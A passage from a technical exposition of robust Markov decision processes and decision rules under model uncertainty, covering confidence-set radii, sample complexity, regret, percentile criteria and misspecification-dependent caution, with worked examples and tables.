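Suppose an agent builds its set from data, using a method that ensures the set contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ. With at least that probability, the robust policy's true return is no lower than its worst-case return over the set. This holds even though the agent used the same data to choose the policy, because the bound holds for every policy at once. An ordinary plan's estimated return has no such guarantee, because an agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high.

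Blesch and Eisenhauer (2021), in *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity*, use a standard formula for the radius of a Kullback-Leibler ball around observed frequencies. With $N$ observations and $k$ possible outcomes, it is

$$\rho = \frac{\chi^2_{k-1,\,1-\delta}}{2N}.$$

The numerator is the value that a chi-squared variable with $k-1$ degrees of freedom stays below with probability 1 − δ. For two outcomes and 95% confidence, it is 3.84. The table applies the formula to the factory machine when 40% of the observed runs at high speed ended in a breakdown.

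| Observed runs | Radius | Highest breakdown probability | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.192 | 0.71 | run gently |
| 25 | 0.077 | 0.59 | run hard |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.50 | run hard |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.45 | run hard |

The radius shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the shift in probability. The largest shift the set allows therefore shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, and halving it takes four times as much data.

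The formula is approximate for small samples and covers only one state and action. If 100 state-action pairs each have an independent 95% set, all 100 sets contain the true probabilities only 0.6% of the time. Raising each set's confidence to 99.95% restores an overall confidence of 95%, but makes every radius about three times as large. No radius can compensate for outcomes missing from the data. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 58% chance of not appearing in 55 observations.

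More data reduce only the sampling error. An agent trained in a simulator learns nothing about how the simulator differs from the real world, so the part of the radius that allows for this difference should not shrink as it collects more data.

### How many samples robust learning needs

Suppose the agent can draw next states from the nominal model for any of $S$ states and $A$ actions, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about

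$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

samples to find a policy within ε of the best, ignoring constants and logarithms. Robust learning aims for a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best guarantee. The table compares the two for sa-rectangular sets, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

| Set | Radius ρ | Samples relative to ordinary learning | Example with γ = 0.99 |
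|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | up to 1 − γ | the same | |
| Total variation | above 1 − γ | (1 − γ)/ρ times as many | a tenth at ρ = 0.1 |
| Pearson χ² | up to (1 − γ)² | the same | |
| Pearson χ² | 1 or more | ρ/(1 − γ) times as many | 100 times at ρ = 1 |
| Kullback-Leibler | below both (1 − γ)² and $p_{\min}$ | the same | |
| Kullback-Leibler | from 1 − γ to log(1/$p_{\min}$) | at least ρe^ρ/(1 − γ) times as many | a few hundred times at ρ = 1 |

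Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* that robust learning with total-variation balls never needs more samples than ordinary learning. The worst-case model in such a ball can move a share ρ of the probability to the worst state at every step, so the advantage of being in a good state does not last. The values of any two states therefore differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma\rho)$, which is about 9 for γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1, whereas without robustness the difference can be close to 100. Because the values vary less, their averages take fewer samples to estimate.

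The other two sets magnify small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare events. In a χ² ball of radius 1, the worst-case probability of an accident is 0.0101 if the nominal probability is 0.0001, and 0.0143 if it is 0.0002. An error of 0.0001 in the estimate moves the worst case by 0.0042. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), χ² sets never reduce the number of samples needed.

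*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) proved the Kullback-Leibler results, including the first lower bounds that cover every radius. The upper and lower bounds match for very small and very large radii but not always in between. Once the radius ρ reaches log(1/$p_{\min}$), the set includes a model in which the process always moves to the worst possible next state. The agent then only has to learn which next states are possible, and about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples are enough for any ε.

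A radius that allows only for sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, and eventually becomes small enough that robustness requires no extra samples. The large multiples in sample size apply to an agent that wants protection against a fixed gap between the nominal model and reality.

### What the caution costs

For total-variation sets and long-run average reward, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the best guaranteed average reward is at most $\rho H$ below the best average reward under the nominal model. Here $H$ is the largest long-run advantage in total reward that one starting state has over another. Since the nominal model belongs to the set, a robust policy loses at most $\rho H$ in average reward if that model is correct.

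Blesch and Eisenhauer measured the cost in a standard investment problem. Each month, a bus fleet manager either maintains a bus's engine, at a cost that rises with its mileage, or replaces it for a fixed price. Future mileage is uncertain. A plug-in plan treats the estimated mileage probabilities as exact, while a robust plan uses a Kullback-Leibler ball with a chosen confidence level for each mileage state. Blesch and Eisenhauer raised the costs above earlier estimates because uncertainty about mileage otherwise had little effect on decisions.

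They first used 4,292 monthly records from 37 real buses, with sets sized for 55 observations per state. In the worst case, buses accumulate mileage faster, yet the robust plans wait longer to replace engines than the plug-in plan does. At 75,000 miles, the plug-in plan keeps the old engine with probability 25% and the 95% robust plan with probability 43%. If the worst case in the 95% set is true, the plug-in plan does 14% worse than its own forecast. But the 95% robust plan beats the plug-in plan only if the truth is at least as bad as the worst case in a 50% set.

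That comparison depends on one data set, so they also ran simulations with many possible true distributions. Each distribution assigned probabilities to three levels of monthly mileage, in steps of 0.1. They drew 100 samples of 55 observations from each distribution and computed plans for each sample at confidence levels from 0 (the plug-in plan) to 1. For each confidence level, they then averaged the plans' performance under the true distribution over the samples. Regret in the table is how far this average falls below what a manager who knows the true distribution would achieve.

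| How to judge performance across the possible truths | Best confidence level | Rank of the plug-in plan |
|---|---|---|
| highest minimum | 0.36 | last |
| lowest maximum regret | 0.1 | second |
| highest plain average | 0 | first |

So robustness helped only a manager who cared about the least favourable of the possible true distributions, and even then the best confidence level was far below the usual 95%. Part of the reason may be that the same distribution governs every mileage state, a link that the rectangular set leaves out. Small radii also worked better in the linear control experiment.

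### Breaking ties between robust policies

Several policies may share the best guarantee but perform very differently under other models in the set. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe an example with a poor state with no reward and a good state with a reward of 1 per step. From the poor state, action 1 reaches the good state with probability ξ and action 2 with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ = 0, neither action reaches the good state, so every policy has a guarantee of 0. But action 2 is better for every other ξ.

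A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy does at least as well under every kernel in the set and strictly better under some. Abate and colleagues prove that whenever the set is s-rectangular, some policy is both best-effort and worst-case optimal. To find one, their algorithm computes all the worst-case optimal policies and keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable kernel. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values rise as the kernel moves away from the worst one.

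They tested this on slippery grids where the agent had two actions for each direction, one with a fixed probability of slipping and one whose probability of slipping was at most that high. PRISM, a widely used planning tool, tended to take whichever action came first in the model file. When the better action came second, PRISM chose it in 21–23% of states, while the new method chose it in all of them. The extra step less than doubled the running time.

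This improvement has almost no downside because it leaves the guarantee unchanged, but it only applies to exact ties. A policy whose guarantee is 0.001 lower is still ruled out, even if it performs much better elsewhere.

### Other rules on one decision table

*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2018) describes a robot that falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Depending on the height of the stairs, the fall breaks either one cupcake, which the customer will accept, or ten, which the customer will not. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or spend time checking the box.

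| Action | One broken | Ten broken | Lowest payoff | Highest regret | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | −4,999 | 4,999 | 1 |

The maxmin rule sends the robot back. *Minimax regret* measures each action against the best action for the actual number of broken cupcakes, and minimises the largest shortfall:

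$$\min_x \max_k \Big[\max_a U_k(a) - \sum_a x_a U_k(a)\Big].$$

As before, $U_k(a)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ under model $k$, and $x$ is a lottery over actions. Here the robot minimises regret by checking. Going back has a regret of 10,000 because the robot may give up a successful delivery, a loss that doesn't count under maxmin. For one decision, minimising regret is no harder than maxmin. The agent finds the best payoff under each model and then solves a linear programme of the same size as the one for maxmin.

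The drawback is that adding an option can change which of the others the robot chooses, even if it does not choose the new one. Suppose the robot could also promise a rush delivery, which is worth 20,000 with one broken cupcake and −30,000 with ten. If it must pick a single action, the highest regrets become 10,000 for continuing, 14,999 for checking, 20,000 for going back and 30,000 for the rush delivery. The robot now continues instead of checking. Under the maxmin rule, it still goes back.

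*Averaging over one prior* means choosing the action that maximises $\sum_k p_k U_k(a)$. This rule needs the least computation in one-stage problems, but its choice can be very sensitive to the prior. At equal odds the robot checks, but it continues if the probability of one broken cupcake is 0.51 and goes back if it is 0.49. Checking is the best choice only when that probability is between 0.4999 and 0.5001.

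Halpern and Leung propose a rule between minimax regret and averaging. Each prior $P$ in the set has a weight $\alpha_P$ between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1, and the agent chooses the action that solves

$$\min_a \max_P \; \alpha_P\, E_P[\mathrm{regret}(a)].$$

After an observation, the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule, multiplies its weight by the probability that prior gave to the observation, and rescales the weights so that the largest is again 1. Suppose both weights start at 1, and a passer-by reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. That report has a probability of 0.90 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are, so the weight of "ten broken" falls to 0.39. The highest weighted regret is then about 3,900 for continuing, 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for going back, so the robot continues. Without the weights, the robot would have learned nothing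 from the report because of belief inertia.

For a finite list of priors, the weights only rescale the constraints of the linear programme, so they add almost no computation. If the data come from a stable source, the weights concentrate on the prior closest to the truth and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility, a change that is appropriate only if a prior in the set is right.

A *percentile criterion* accepts a small, explicit risk of failure. With a distribution over models, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return that it will reach with probability at least 1 − δ:

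$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\nolimits_{\theta}\big[R(\pi,\theta)\ge y\big]\ge 1-\delta.$$

Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied this criterion for MDPs in 2010. When only the rewards are uncertain and follow a Gaussian distribution, convex optimisation solves it efficiently, but other forms are intractable.

The worst case over a set that contains the model with probability 1 − δ is a lower bound on this criterion, but it can be very loose. Suppose 100 uncertain rewards have a joint Gaussian distribution. The return of a fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so it has a 95% chance of being no more than 1.6 standard deviations below its mean. The worst case over the usual 95% ellipsoid for all 100 rewards is 11.2 standard deviations below the mean. The gap is this large because the ellipsoid has to contain all 100 rewards at once, which is far more than the agent needs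 to bound a single return.

The percentile criterion does not depend on how bad the remaining outcomes are. With δ = 0.05, the delivery robot continues once the probability of ten broken cupcakes falls to 5%, even if failure would cost a million.

### Regret is hard to compute in planning problems

In a robust MDP, the regret of a policy π is

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\Big[\max_{\pi'} R(\pi',P) - R(\pi,P)\Big],$$

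the largest shortfall from the policy that would have been best if the kernel had been known. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, show that computing this can be intractable even for sa-rectangular sets. For the same sets, value iteration easily finds the policy's worst-case return.

Nature maximises regret by hurting the agent's policy while helping the best alternative. These aims can conflict because both policies may pass through the same uncertain transitions. The proof uses this conflict to encode a logical formula of the kind used in the 3-SAT reduction. Each appearance of a variable has its own state, which nature can set to true or false independently. One policy earns 1 if every clause contains a true condition. The other picks a variable at random and loses 1 if all of that variable's appearances agree.

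The gap between the two policies can reach 2 only if nature's settings are consistent and satisfy the formula. If the formula has no solution, the gap is at most $2-1/n$ for $n$ variables. A further construction makes the first policy optimal under every kernel, so the gap becomes the second policy's regret, up to a known constant. A fast way to check whether a policy's regret is below a given limit would therefore imply P = NP. The $1/n$ difference between the two cases shrinks as $n$ grows, so this proof does not show that rough approximation is hard.

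If the process can return to the same uncertain transition, the worst kernel may not be at a corner of the set. In one of their examples, one transition probability $x$ can range from 0 to 1, and the difference between two policies is $x(1-x)/(4-x)$. The two policies do equally well at either end of the range, and the gap between them peaks in the interior, at $4-2\sqrt3$, or about 0.54.

Finding the policy with the lowest regret is also NP-hard for sa-rectangular sets. With arbitrary linear constraints on the kernel, evaluating one policy's regret is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial inequality holds for all real values of its variables.

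Engelen and colleagues suggest preparing a small *portfolio* of policies for different parts of the set, then learning which works best in the real environment. Under each kernel, a portfolio's regret is the regret of its best member. In a simulated data centre with two uncertain parameters, the estimated maximum regret was 14.3 with one policy, 3.9 with two and 0.8 with ten. These figures come from 1,000 sampled parameter settings, so they understate the true maximum regret, and they don't account for the trial runs needed to find the best member. After 10,000 trial runs, the learner identified the best of ten policies only about half the time, though the one it recommended was usually almost as good.

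### Doubt that depends on how well the models fit

All these rules leave the agent to decide how much to distrust its models. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets the data decide. The agent has a list of models $q$ with ordinary Bayesian weights $\mu(q)$, but allows for the possibility that none is exactly right. It values an action by

$$\sum_q \mu(q)\,\min_P\Big\{E_P[u(a)] + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,D(P\,\|\,q)\Big\}.$$

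For each model, nature may choose a different distribution but pays for the divergence, as in risk-sensitive control. The number κ measures the agent's concern. At κ = 0 the rule is ordinary expected utility, and as κ grows it approaches the worst case over everything the models consider possible. After $t$ observations, the agent sets

$$\kappa_t = \frac{1}{c\,t}\,\log\frac{\text{highest likelihood of the data under a broad class of distributions}}{\text{highest likelihood of the data under the agent's own models}}.$$

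If one of the agent's models is right, this ratio grows too slowly to matter, and the concern fades. If all of them are wrong, κ settles at a positive level.

In the earlier coin example, with models of 20% and 90% and 120 heads in 200 tosses, the 90% model gets nearly all the Bayesian weight. But a 60% chance of heads fits the data better by 0.31 per toss on the logarithmic scale. With $c = 0.1$, κ is 3.1, and the agent values a ticket that pays 1 on heads at 0.63. It therefore refuses to pay 0.80, unlike the earlier agents. With $c = 1$, the agent values the ticket at 0.88, so its concern is too weak to make it refuse.

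Lanzani proves that for every decision problem, some $c$ meets two requirements. The agent's long-run average payoff is at most slightly below the best that any action guarantees against every outcome, and if one of the models is nearly right, the agent does almost as well as an ordinary Bayesian who looks only one step ahead. Rules that always react much more strongly or much more weakly to the same evidence fail one of these requirements in some problems. An agent that is too lenient ends up maximising expected utility under its best-fitting models, and one that is too demanding ends up with the maxmin rule. The theorem does not give a way to find $c$ without knowing the problem, and the model does not cover planning, because the agent considers only the next payoff.

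The agent's behaviour may also never settle. In Lanzani's example, a central bank's models explain the results of a cautious policy well, so the bank becomes less concerned that they are wrong and tries a more aggressive policy. The models fit the results of that policy badly, so the concern returns and the bank goes back to the cautious policy.
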